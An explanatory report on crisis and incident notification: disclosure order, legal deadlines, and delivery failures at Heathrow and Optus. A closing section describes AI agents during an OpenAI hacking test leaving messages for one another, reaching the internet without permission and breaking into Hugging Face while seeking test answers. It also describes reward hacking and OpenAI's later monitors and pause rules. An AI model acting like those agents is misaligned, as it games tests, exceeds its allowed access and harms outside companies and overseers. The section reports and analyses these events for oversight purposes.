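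The students did not always notice who had spoken first. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, whether the politician had publicly admitted his own behaviour. The average was 6.00 among those who had read his basic confession and 4.28 among those who had read the committee's statement. Comparing the committee's version with all the confessions gave a correlation of magnitude 0.23. This is a modest effect, given that the students had just read the news and were simply asked who revealed it. The question did not measure the politician's reputation. Newspaper readers who half remember a headline may notice the difference even less.

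The benefit also depends on the audience. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), self-disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, so a company that praises its own openness may lose some of the advantage. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real cases and found that the strategy may work differently across cultures, though six pairs are too few to separate the effect of culture from other differences between the cases.

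A more basic limitation is that these comparisons cover only crises that became public, whether the company or somebody else revealed them. An executive deciding whether to disclose also considers the chance that nobody will ever find out. Suppose disclosure does 60 units of damage to the company's reputation, exposure by others does 100, and a crisis that stays secret does none. Disclosure is then better for its reputation only if the chance of exposure is above 60%. An executive who puts the chance at 30% expects 30 units of damage from silence and 60 from disclosure, and will stay silent.

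Such an executive may well be underestimating the risk of exposure, as Uber's did, but the calculation also leaves out the customers, who need a warning just as much whether that risk is 30% or 90%. The communications office can reasonably advise on how a warning should read, but the company shouldn't decide whether to send one based on a forecast of press coverage.

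## Which outsiders are told first

A company that decides to tell outsiders about an incident must also decide in what order to tell them. In a large incident, there are usually separate groups of people who may be in danger, who may be able to reduce the harm, who have a legal right to know, and who would have good reason to feel wronged if they learned the news from a journalist.

Outsiders who are in danger or able to help should be told first, because every minute of delay can make the harm worse. Nuclear plants therefore call local authorities before the federal regulator. Sometimes the person to tell is someone other than the one in danger. An airline, for example, protects its passengers mainly by warning the pilot.

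Legal rights to be notified are harder to rank. Most laws set a deadline, and a company can meet several deadlines by acting early. A few laws instead set the order in which people must be told, and two of those can conflict.

### Families before the public

The US Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act of 1996 requires airlines to plan to notify passengers' families before they make any names public. The airline must tell each family, in person if practicable, as soon as it has verified that their relative was on board, even if it is still checking the rest of the list. The US Department of Defense withholds the name of a dead service member until 24 hours after telling the next of kin.

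Neither rule keeps the event secret. An airline can announce a crash within minutes and hold back only the names. The public rarely needs those to stay safe, so the delay harms almost nobody, and it spares a parent from reading a child's name on a news site. The case for waiting is much weaker when other people's safety depends on knowing the name. If someone dies of an infectious disease, for example, recent contacts may need to know at once who it was.

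Telling families first does them little good if nobody has checked the message, or if nobody corrects a mistake quickly. In January 2006, relatives waiting near the Sago coal mine in West Virginia heard that 12 trapped miners were alive. Almost three hours passed before the company told them that only one had survived.

### The exchange before everyone

Australia's main stock exchange, the ASX, has a much stricter rule about the order of disclosure. Under rule 15.7, in ASX's *Requirements for documents* (2019), a listed company must not give information meant for the market to "any person" until the exchange confirms that it has released the information. A note to the rule forbids giving it to journalists, even under embargo. ASX's *Short summaries of Listing Rule policy* (2026) still listed the rule in August 2026, and explains that it helps give all investors equal access. NSX's *Continuous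 Disclosure* also requires companies listed on the NSX, a smaller Australian exchange, to tell the exchange before making any other public announcement.

A companion rule, 3.1, requires companies to tell the ASX "immediately" about anything a reasonable person would expect to materially affect their share price. ASX's *Guidance Note 8* (2021) explains that this means promptly and without delay while the market is open, and usually before trading resumes if it is closed. It describes a company that took about 70 minutes to request a trading halt after details of a planned acquisition leaked, and another 20 to make an announcement. Australia's corporate regulator issued the company an infringement notice.

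A company listed on the ASX, Australia's main stock exchange, can delay an announcement if the facts are too uncertain to announce, the information remains confidential and a reasonable person would not expect disclosure. In 2024 the ASX added an example of a data breach to its disclosure guidance. According to Mallesons' *ASX provides welcome cyber breach disclosure guidance*, the company in the example can consult regulators in confidence without losing this exemption. But notifying the people whose data the hackers took would end the confidentiality, so the ASX considers it "prudent" for the company to release a market announcement first.

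Investors then hear about the breach before the victims do. The gap need only be a few minutes, which is probably harmless in most data breaches. A more serious problem is that a company that isn't ready to face the market has a reason to delay warning its customers. The exemption has limits. Lane and Jones (2024) point out in *Listed Entities Cyber Update* that a company can't keep calling the facts uncertain unless it is taking reasonable steps to establish them. They advise starting a draft announcement as soon as anyone identifies a breach.

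### Regulators and victims in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separate rules for notifying regulators and affected people. An organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them "without undue delay". This second duty has no fixed limit in hours, and the organisation can tell people before it notifies the authority. If thieves have just taken customers' bank details, the customers should hear well before the 72 hours are up so that they can warn their banks, which the regulator can't do for them.

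The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cyber security law for important services such as energy and transport, uses staged reports:

| Report | Time limit | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | Whether someone probably caused it deliberately, and whether it could affect other countries |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact |
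| Final report | One month after the incident notification | The likely cause, the full impact and the remedies |

Each report covers roughly what a competent team should know by the time it is due. An engineer can usually say after a day whether an attack looks deliberate, but may need weeks to explain how the intruder got in. Because the reports are staged, an organisation can't use the common excuse that it must finish investigating before it tells anyone. The reports go to a national response team or another authority, which should reply to the early warning within 24 hours where possible. The organisation must also tell its customers, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to disrupt their service.

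The EU is considering looser rules for reporting personal data breaches. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations should report a breach to the regulator only if it is likely to cause a high risk, and should have 96 hours to do it, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. The Commission also proposed a single EU portal for reports under five laws, including GDPR and NIS2. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. They kept the higher threshold and the 96 hours, but wanted an entry point in each country instead of one EU portal, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. On 24 November negotiations were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026),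 so the 72-hour rule still applies.

The higher threshold matters more than the extra day. At present, a regulator hears about breaches of moderate risk and can order the organisation to tell the people affected if it thinks the risk is higher than the organisation does. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* notes that the change would align the threshold for telling the regulator with the one for telling individuals. An organisation that wrongly judged a risk to be moderate would then tell neither, and nobody outside could correct the mistake.

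### American deadlines

Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cyber incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists this among the duties that will continue alongside newer rules. The US Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, an exception that rule 15.7 lacks. The SEC is also reviewing its disclosure rules for public companies almost line by line. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) says final rules on some of the proposed changes could come in early 2027, so the cyber deadline may change.

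A separate US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), covers sectors such as energy, health care and transport. Organisations will have to report a substantial incident to the federal cyber security agency, CISA, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties are not yet in force. The final rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

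CISA wants these reports partly so that it can warn the next targets. Chris Butera, a senior official there, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". By that reasoning, an agency that can help others should be told early, even if it cannot help the organisation that reports.

### When the clock starts

The length of a deadline can be misleading, because the rules start counting at different moments.

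| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, ransom payment | The payment | 24 hours |
| CIRCIA, incident | Reasonable belief that it has happened | 72 hours |
| NIS2, early warning | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours |
| GDPR, regulator | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours |
| ASX rule 3.1 | The company knows, or should know, of information that would affect the price | Immediately |
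| SEC | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days |

There is little doubt about when an event such as a payment happened, but it is less clear when an organisation became aware of an incident. European data protection authorities count an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and allow it a short investigation first. Materiality is the easiest of the three to postpone, because it is a judgement about investors that executives and lawyers can discuss for weeks.

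Suppose a company notices an intrusion on a Monday and confirms on Wednesday that the hackers copied personal data. GDPR requires it to tell the regulator by Saturday. If the company also decides on Wednesday that the breach is material, its SEC disclosure is due the following Tuesday, eight days after the discovery. If it decides three weeks after the discovery, the disclosure is due on day 25, and cutting the limit from four business days to one would bring that forward only to day 22. At Three Mile Island, too, the delay came from recognising the emergency rather than from making the phone calls.

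A late judgement can delay other notices too. An Australian company that considers a breach material will announce it to the market before telling its customers, while one that considers it immaterial can tell them straight away. A company that can't decide may tell neither the market nor its customers, which is worse for the customers than either decision.

Regulators have tried to stop companies from putting off deciding whether an incident is material. The SEC requires companies to judge materiality "without unreasonable delay" after discovering an incident. Lane and Jones explain that the ASX's duty to disclose also applies from when a company ought to have known, so executives gain nothing by avoiding the facts. They add that the ASX expects disclosure if a company is unsure whether information would move the price. But people can still argue afterwards about what was "unreasonable"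 or what a company "ought" to have known. A company can be more precise in its own notification order by giving a named person 24 hours to decide, and treating the incident as material if that person hasn't decided by then.

Australia's Privacy Act gives organisations generous time for judgement. An organisation that suspects a serious data breach has up to 30 days to assess it, and the duty to notify begins only when it has reasonable grounds to believe the breach happened.

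### An airline's first day

In an invented example, an airline's shares trade only in Sydney, and its Belgian subsidiary flies and employs staff in Europe. At 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, an engineer finds that hackers have altered the aircraft weights that pilots use to calculate take-off speeds, so a pilot could try to take off too slowly. The hackers have also copied some files, but nobody yet knows what is in them.

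| Time since discovery | Notice or finding | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Operations staff tell all crews to stop using the figures, and hold planes on the ground | Pilots can prevent a crash |
| 15 minutes | The airline tells air traffic control, the aviation safety regulators and the software supplier, in confidence | Other airlines may use the same software |
| 20 minutes | It asks the ASX for a trading halt and bars executives from trading | The news will soon leak |
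| 50 minutes | It gives the ASX a short announcement | The exchange must come before the public |
| As soon as the ASX confirms release | It texts passengers and emails staff, then tells the press | They need an explanation |
| 5 hours | Investigators confirm that the files hold staff passport numbers and bank details | This starts the GDPR clock |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | It updates the ASX, then warns the staff once the update is out | They can protect their accounts |
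| 24 hours | Latest time for the NIS2 early warning in Belgium | Legal deadline |
| 72 hours | Latest time for the NIS2 incident notification | Legal deadline |
| 77 hours | Latest time to notify the Belgian data protection authority | Legal deadline |

The last three rows are deadlines, but a sensible airline would send the early warning on the first afternoon. It would also tell the data protection authority about the stolen files on the same day as the staff, because the authority will hear from worried employees anyway. If the EU adopts the 96-hour deadline, the final row will move to 101 hours. The NIS2 final report would follow about a month later.

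Passengers were in the most danger at 11 a.m., but once their planes stay at the gate they are safe and can reasonably wait 50 minutes for an explanation. Passengers already in the air depend on their crews, who need to recalculate landing speeds by hand, and telling the whole cabin would do no good.

If a plane had already crashed, the airline would also notify families separately. It could still warn other crews and announce the accident immediately, but it would withhold the names.

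### Where the two rules collide

Warning the crews is the difficult step. Read literally, rule 15.7 forbids the airline to tell "any person" that hackers have altered its flight data until the ASX has released the news. A message to hundreds of pilots is also very unlikely to stay confidential. But if one of the airline's planes takes off every four minutes, 12 more would take off with the wrong figures during a 50-minute wait for the announcement.

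Telling the pilots and the exchange at the same moment would delay the warning to the pilots, because somebody has to write the announcement and a director may want to read it first. It would also break ASX rule 15.7, which requires the company to have the exchange's confirmation before it tells anyone else. The ASX does allow simultaneous notice in one case. If the information becomes available while its announcements office is closed, a company may give it to an overseas exchange that requires it, as long as the company sends it to the ASX at the same time. Rule 15.7 contains no similar exception for people in danger.

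Splitting the message works better. The crews need to know that they should discard the figures and calculate the speeds by hand, but not that hackers were responsible, what else the hackers took or what it might cost the company. Airlines routinely send crews corrections to flight data, so the instruction is much less likely to count as news for the market. The trading halt then protects investors if someone guesses the rest. A halt that begins on Tuesday morning can last until trading opens on Thursday, which leaves plenty of time for a short announcement.

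The later notices only need to go out at nearly the same time. The airline can prepare texts to passengers and staff in advance and send them automatically when the ASX confirms the release. The messages should agree on the facts but needn't be identical, because employees want to know what to do about their bank accounts, while investors want to know how long the planes will be grounded.

The conflict would be sharper at 2 a.m., when the announcements office is closed and a literal reading of the rule could keep the airline silent until morning. But the shares don't trade in Sydney at that hour, so a warning does investors little harm if the announcement comes before trading opens. The ASX says it applies its rules according to their "spirit, intention and purpose", and it is unlikely to punish an airline for keeping planes on the ground. The airline should still raise the question with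 the exchange when it writes the order, so that a duty manager doesn't have to interpret a listing rule at 2 a.m. If no one can reach the exchange and the instruction can't be separated from the news, the safety warning should go out anyway, because investors can recover money or sue for it.

### The burden of early reports

The airline owes reports to at least five outside bodies in its first four days, and each may call back with questions. Companies object that this takes skilled people away from dealing with the attack. In a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission accepts that organisations may have to report the same event to different authorities in several countries. The US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal cyber reporting requirements in 2023, run by 22 agencies. Many organisations that commented on the CIRCIA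 rule wanted CISA to narrow it and align it with other reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that the rule as drafted would cover about 316,000 organisations.

This is good evidence that the rules overlap and that companies dislike them, but much weaker evidence that reporting slows the response. Showing that would require comparing how quickly similar teams contained similar attacks with and without early reports. In its 2024 cost estimate, CISA expected companies to spend the most on learning what the rule required, then on preserving records, with the reports themselves third. But an average cost over several years is a poor guide to the first few hours, when one engineer's time may be worth far more than usual.

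The burden of reporting depends a lot on how many forms are required and who writes them. Suppose five responders have 40 working hours between them on the first day, and each of five authorities requires its own two-hour form. The forms take 10 hours, a quarter of the team's time. A single form that reaches all five takes two hours, or 5%. If a colleague outside the technical team writes it from the incident log, the responders may lose only a few minutes answering questions.

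This is the reasoning behind the EU's plan to "report once, share many", as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes it. National entry points would give a company that operates in several countries less relief than a single portal would, though the governments also want clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). Common forms may help sooner. In June the EU's data protection board adopted a breach template with ready-made options, intended to save time, especially for smaller organisations, according to *ÚOOÚ* on the Czech news site ParlamentníListy.cz. The CIRCIA rule would let a company skip a report to CISA if it has already reported to an agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

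Merging the reports to authorities is mostly sensible, because their staff can read the same form. Merged reports don't help pilots, families or people whose bank details have been stolen, who need their own messages. A company that is short-staffed on the first day should therefore shorten its reports to officials before it delays a warning to anyone in danger.

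## Whether the message arrives

An organisation that knows whom to warn first still has to reach them. A message can go to an old address, or a call can ring on a phone nobody hears. The crisis may have disabled the channel, or a recipient may read the message without realising what it means. In most of these cases the sender's log looks the same as it would if the recipient had received and understood the warning.

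Several of these failures can happen at once. In November 2018 a wildfire destroyed most of Paradise, California. According to the Ash Center's *Paradise Revisited* (2026), only about a third of residents had signed up for emergency alerts, and up to 60% of the alerts sent to them failed to connect. Some phones were off or silenced, some numbers were out of date, and the fire burned phone towers and cables. Based on those figures, the alerts may have reached only about 13% of residents.

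Offices can lose their communication channels too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Professional Security's *Crisis communications report* mentions Outlook and Teams among the affected services. Staff who planned to report an IT failure by email would have had trouble doing so. In a break-in, email may still work while the intruder reads it, so the intruder can learn from an emailed warning that staff have discovered the break-in.

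### A silent phone at Heathrow

A transformer failed at a substation near London's Heathrow airport at 23:21 on 20 March 2025, according to the *North Hyde Review Final Report*, the official account by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator. The fire that followed cut power to the airport. Heathrow later asked Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary and one of its non-executive directors, to review its response.

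Heathrow's alert system sent an alarm to all relevant staff at 00:21 and another at 01:52. The chief executive, Thomas Woldbye, slept through both, and through several calls. The BBC's *Heathrow chief asleep as airport closed* reports that his bedside phone was on silent. City AM's *Heathrow ‘responded well’ to power outage despite sleeping CEO, report says* quotes the review as saying that the phone had "gone into silent mode" without his knowledge. He learned of the closure at about 06:45, more than six hours after the first alarm.

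Javier Echave, the chief operating officer, had decided at 01:15 to stop all flights. Travel Weekly's *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown for now* reports Kelly's conclusion that Woldbye's absence had "no impact" on this decision. Kelly isn't independent of the airport, and the conclusion rests partly on Echave's and Woldbye's opinion that Woldbye would have decided the same. But the timing supports it, because Echave acted 54 minutes after the first alarm without waiting for Woldbye to call back. If the closure had required the chief executive's approval, staff might have waited another five and a half hours.

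Kelly recommended that Heathrow consider a second means of contacting key people in serious incidents, besides calls from its F24 alert system. The Independent reports that the airport had already started on this, and Heathrow promises in *Kelly Review published* to carry out all the recommendations. The alarms and calls that night apparently all went to the same phone, so repeating them did not help.

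### Fourteen hours without emergency calls

On 18 September 2025 a firewall upgrade at Optus, one of Australia's largest telecoms companies, blocked many calls to 000, the national emergency number. Ordinary calls still worked, which made the fault hard to notice. Of 605 people who tried to reach 000, 455 never got through, and press reports link between two and four deaths to the outage. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* (2025) sets out the timeline Optus gave the Australian Senate, with times in eastern Australian time.

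The fault began at 12:17 a.m. Engineers at Optus and its contractor Nokia saw warning signs within about half an hour but did not investigate them properly. From 10:13 a.m., five customers rang the call centre to say they couldn't reach 000. Staff followed a script, checking whether the caller was in immediate danger and then looking for a technical fault in the phone or the nearby network. They did not pass on any of the five reports. One caller asked for advice on buying a new handset, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society.

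Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service rang, at 1:15 p.m. according to Optus or 1:31 according to TelSoc. The last emergency call failed at 2:31 p.m., so the ambulance service's warning led to a repair within 76 minutes. If Optus had responded the same way to the first customer's warning, the outage would have ended before 11:30 a.m., three hours sooner.

Optus told several outsiders quickly once it had recognised the fault, but it took about a day to tell them how serious it was.

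| Recipient | First notice, Thursday | Learned how serious it was |
|---|---|---|
| Telstra, which answers 000 calls | About 2:20 p.m., by text | 5:45 p.m. Friday, from a televised press conference |
| The communications minister's office | 2:34 p.m., by phone | About 3:40 p.m. Friday, from the department |
| The regulator, ACMA | About 2:34 p.m., by phone | 2:36 p.m. Friday |
| The communications department | 2:45 p.m., by an email that nobody read | 3:30 p.m. Friday, from ACMA |
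| Optus's chief executive | 2:51 p.m., in conversation | About 7:45 a.m. Friday |

According to the early notices, the fault had affected about ten calls. By 7:50 p.m. on Thursday, engineers had found 100 affected customers. The head of corporate affairs heard the new figure about 15 minutes later but did not tell the chief executive, Stephen Rue. She later told senators she regretted this. At 8:43 p.m. a customer told the call centre about a death, and staff heard of a second 15 minutes later. Their manager did not hear about either until 11:06 p.m. At 12:25 a.m. the manager emailed several vice presidents and a director, who did not see the message until morning.

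Rue learned of the deaths 11 hours after the first report, and told the regulator, ACMA, almost seven hours later. "It was important to have the facts," he told senators, according to SBS News' *'What were you doing?'*. A staged report would have met that concern. At 8 a.m. he could have told ACMA that two people had apparently died, that hundreds of calls had failed and that both numbers might change.

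The outage was over before most of the notices went out, so these delays did not prolong it. They may have held up help for people who had failed to get through. Optus knew by about midnight that more than 500 further customers might have been affected, but it did not start calling to check on them until 12:04 p.m. on Friday. It learned of a third death during those calls. If police forces had known the true scale on Thursday night, they could have started knocking on doors.

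### An address that had changed a week earlier

The communications department created a new address for outage notices on 27 August and told telecoms companies about it on 11 September, according to iTnews' *Optus used wrong email address to inform gov of Triple Zero outage*. The next day Optus replied that it had updated its IT system. It sent 272 notices to the new address, but sent the two emails about the emergency-call failure to the old one.

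Officials first told the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2025) that the old mailbox was redundant. A colleague corrected them, saying the department still used it for other purposes, such as weather alerts. Nobody looked at the Optus emails until after ACMA rang on Friday afternoon. James Chisholm, a deputy secretary, argued that Optus had not notified the department, because "notification occurs when it is given to the right recipient".

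The most likely explanation is that Optus had two contact lists, with the new address in its automatic system and an older one in the list used by the government affairs employee who wrote these emails by hand. The email chain released by Optus (2025) shows that when the department pointed out the mistake the following Monday, the employee promised to "add this email to our database". Companies tend to write notifications by hand in unusual cases, so in a crisis they may depend on the list they use least.

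Sending the emails to the right address might not have helped much. The second email said that services were back to normal and that "10 calls may have been impacted". A member of the minister's staff also received the emails and did not pass them on to the department, according to AAP's *Optus sent triple zero outage email to wrong address*. One official told senators that the notice looked like one of the tens of notices that arrive each day, but later said that the department acts on every notice about 000. Nobody at the department read it in time, so we can't know whether they would have treated it as routine or acted on it.

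### Messages that arrived and misled

Telstra received two texts one second apart, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* (2025). The first reported a problem with emergency calls in two states, possibly since 3 a.m. The second reported that Optus had resolved it and that only about ten calls were affected. An email that afternoon mentioned a "significant outage" but gave a repair time a day in the future. Telstra told the Senate inquiry that it first learned of the incident from the press conference, although its staff had already received texts, a phone call and emails about it.

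The figure of ten was wrong partly because of how Optus counted. Blocked calls never reached the part of the network that normally records them, and when Nokia searched its data at 3:48 p.m. it found no failed calls. A careful notice would have explained where the number came from and that the true total could be much higher, which would have given the recipients a reason to ask again that evening.

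### The independent review

Optus's board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company. Newell, in *Optus triple-0 failure*, quotes Schott's criticism of "poor internal information flow" and a "siloed working culture". The networks team kept control of the incident and did not recognise how serious it was. Schott thought a central crisis team should have taken over on Thursday evening, but it did so only on Friday morning. The review also found misspelt or outdated email addresses. One crisis manual was more than 40 pages long, and Schott thought nobody would read it in a crisis. The board accepted all 21 recommendations, one of which encourages staff to raise doubts outside their own group.

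Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) criticises the review for listing ten mistakes by engineers without asking why each had seemed reasonable at the time. The criticism is fair and also applies to the notices, since telling employees to be more careful with addresses would leave two contact lists in place. But the blog praises Schott's observation that a small trained team that can adapt is more useful than a long document covering every scenario.

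In July 2026 the regulator took Optus to court. ACMA (2026) alleges that the company breached two legal duties on 1,005 occasions. Both duties concern connecting emergency calls, not the late notices.

### How often organisations reach their people

Most of the available figures come from the Business Continuity Institute (BCI), a professional body for people who plan for disruption. Its surveys mainly show what those practitioners believe about their own organisations, and companies that sell alert systems have sponsored several of the surveys.

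In a BCI survey taken while organisations were rebuilding their training after covid, 73.1% said they could start their response within 30 minutes, according to Professional Security. Respondents believed they were getting faster, but the improvement is hard to see over a longer period. BCI (2015) had already reported that more than three quarters of activations came within 30 minutes of an incident, although the two questions were not quite the same.

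Starting to notify people within 30 minutes is also a much easier target than reaching them in that time. Heathrow's alarm went out to everyone on the list, but its chief executive didn't hear about the closure until breakfast. The share of people who reply within a set time would be a better measure, but in 2015 over a quarter of plans didn't ask for a reply.

BCI's newest survey, the *Emergency & Crisis Communications Report 2026* (2026), produced with the alert company Everbridge, lists outdated contact details, unresponsive staff and poor coordination between teams as reasons for missed contacts, but its summary gives no percentages. The 2025 survey found much the same obstacles. In its announcement of the 2026 results, BCI (2026) adds the availability of devices. It also notes that practitioners are generally confident of getting the response they expect, but that confidence has little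 basis in organisations that have never counted replies.

### The remedies and what they cost

Acknowledged receipt, in which the recipient confirms that a notice has arrived, probably gives the most protection for the effort, since it usually takes one phone call. ChannelNews' *Optus Repeats Email Blunder in Triple Zero Outage Alert* reports that Optus misspelt Telstra's address too, but discovered the mistake by calling Telstra. The email, first sent at 3:17 p.m., reached the right address at 3:26. Nobody confirmed receipt of the emails to the department, which went unread for more than 24 hours.

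A person has to acknowledge the message, because a delivery receipt can come from a phone whose owner is asleep. The sender should also ask the recipient to repeat the main facts, which might have shown that Telstra's staff had not grasped the scale of the outage. The sender should keep working in the meantime, or the acknowledgement becomes an approval the sender has to wait for. With dozens of recipients, someone has to spend time chasing those who don't answer.

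Stand-ins with authority take more effort to arrange because they have to be awake or able to be woken. Optus's midnight email went to several senior people, none of whom was watching for it. If seven vice presidents shared the night duty, each would give up one night a week. The chief executive also has to accept that a deputy may make a decision as large as closing an airport without asking. This may be harder, although it worked well at Heathrow.

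A second channel helps only if it still works when the first fails. Two apps on the same phone can both fail if the phone is on silent or its battery is flat. A telecoms company whose executives use its own network could be unable to reach them during a major outage, such as the one that cut off 10 million Optus customers in 2023. Landlines and spare phones on another network are cheap, but they add numbers that can go out of date. To work during an intrusion, the backup also needs accounts outside the company's login system, which staff must set up beforehand. Messages on those accounts are harder to keep for a later investigation, so someone has to copy them into the log.

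A single successful drill proves little. If all 20 people on a list answer one unannounced call, the chance of missing any given person could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Four clean drills lower that limit to about 4%. The calculation treats each call as independent, so the drills should fall at different hours, with at least one on a public holiday. At ten minutes per person, four drills take about 13 hours of staff time a year, which is less than most people expect, plus some lost sleep. Warning people beforehand would make the results look better than they should, as predictable exercises did at the nuclear plants.

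According to Professional Security's *BCI emergency and crisis communications report* (2024), 75% of organisations in the BCI's 2024 survey, sponsored by F24, said they exercised their plans at least once a year. A yearly exercise would probably have missed an address that changed one week before the crisis. Whoever changes a contact should have every team and system that might use it send a test message the same day, and should wait for the replies.

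The last remedy is to require the receiving body to watch its inbox. Senators asked why the department had not set up automatic forwarding from the old mailbox, and officials answered that the law made Optus responsible for notifying the department. They were right about the law, but the department could have prevented the failure more easily. Australian rules require telecoms companies to report major outages to several bodies, as the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187* sets out, so each company has many addresses to keep current. One forwarding rule at the department would have protected every company that still used the old address.

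Watching the inbox properly takes more work than forwarding it. New reporting rules in July 2025 greatly increased the number of notices, and somebody has to read tens of them a day, including at night, to find the one that matters. A separate phone line for reporting failed emergency calls would reduce that work. The person who answers it could also ask the company how it knows that only ten calls failed.

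## Who hears first inside an AI developer

Staff at an AI developer can see a model behave oddly and disagree about what kind of event it is, and the label they choose affects who hears about it. At Optus, by contrast, nobody doubted that the failure was an emergency once the company had tested its emergency calls.

On 12 May 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI couldn't reach a file it needed for a training task, so it left a note on a shared server asking other agents for it. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps.) A researcher could call this a faulty task and repair it before the next training run. A security engineer could call it misuse of the server and restrict access. A safety specialist could call it misalignment, because agents that were supposed to work alone were trying to cooperate. Each would have a point, but the researcher would probably tell the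 training team and the engineer would tell the head of security, so the news might never reach anyone who would think of stopping the run.

Researchers have some reason to treat odd behaviour as routine. Models have long scored well in ways their trainers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes most cases as simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. If staff reported every shortcut to the chief executive, the chief executive would soon stop reading the reports.

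OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cyber security incidents, so staff may have to classify an incident before they know which plan to follow. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit either category.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were looking for the answers. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, and was running them without some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure what they could do. The dates below come from OpenAI's two accounts of the incident.

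| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents, and a message board grows from it |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this activity and an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board, and they advise that the test need not stop |
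| 5 July | After the shared server fails, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Another security alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
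| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Two groups of OpenAI staff had therefore seen the message board before 5 July. But OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They treated the event as a security breach, and they handled the breach competently. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' access and told the outside company that makes the server software about the flaw within a day. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and had a new board the same day.

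The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is harder to explain. The on-call staff had traced the alert to the test and knew that the agents were using the server to communicate. OpenAI hasn't published the staff's reasons. They may have expected agents to attack things during a hacking test, and so taken an attack as a sign that the test was working as planned. That would be an understandable mistake, but the decision left the agents running for another two weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

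OpenAI then found the connection partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what they had done elsewhere. Investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and rang the company, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected it within a day of the alert because OpenAI asked about specific login details, whereas on 17 July it had asked only whether the incident affected its data.

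These accounts come from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but in August OpenAI was still reviewing why the early warnings had gone no further. It's also easier to recognise important warnings once the outcome is known. Even so, a message from either group to the July incident leaders would have given them a reason to ask, before restarting the tests, what the agents were doing.

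### Thirty minutes to rule out danger

OpenAI changed its alert system after the incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine what a model does and, where possible, its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

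Paging all three teams at once means nobody has to decide first whether the event is a research finding, a breach or a danger. On 27 June, staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false before continuing, and they couldn't have, because it was accurate. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts. The June alert came from a security tool that had noticed agents scanning the network, and a similar alert today might get a lower grade.

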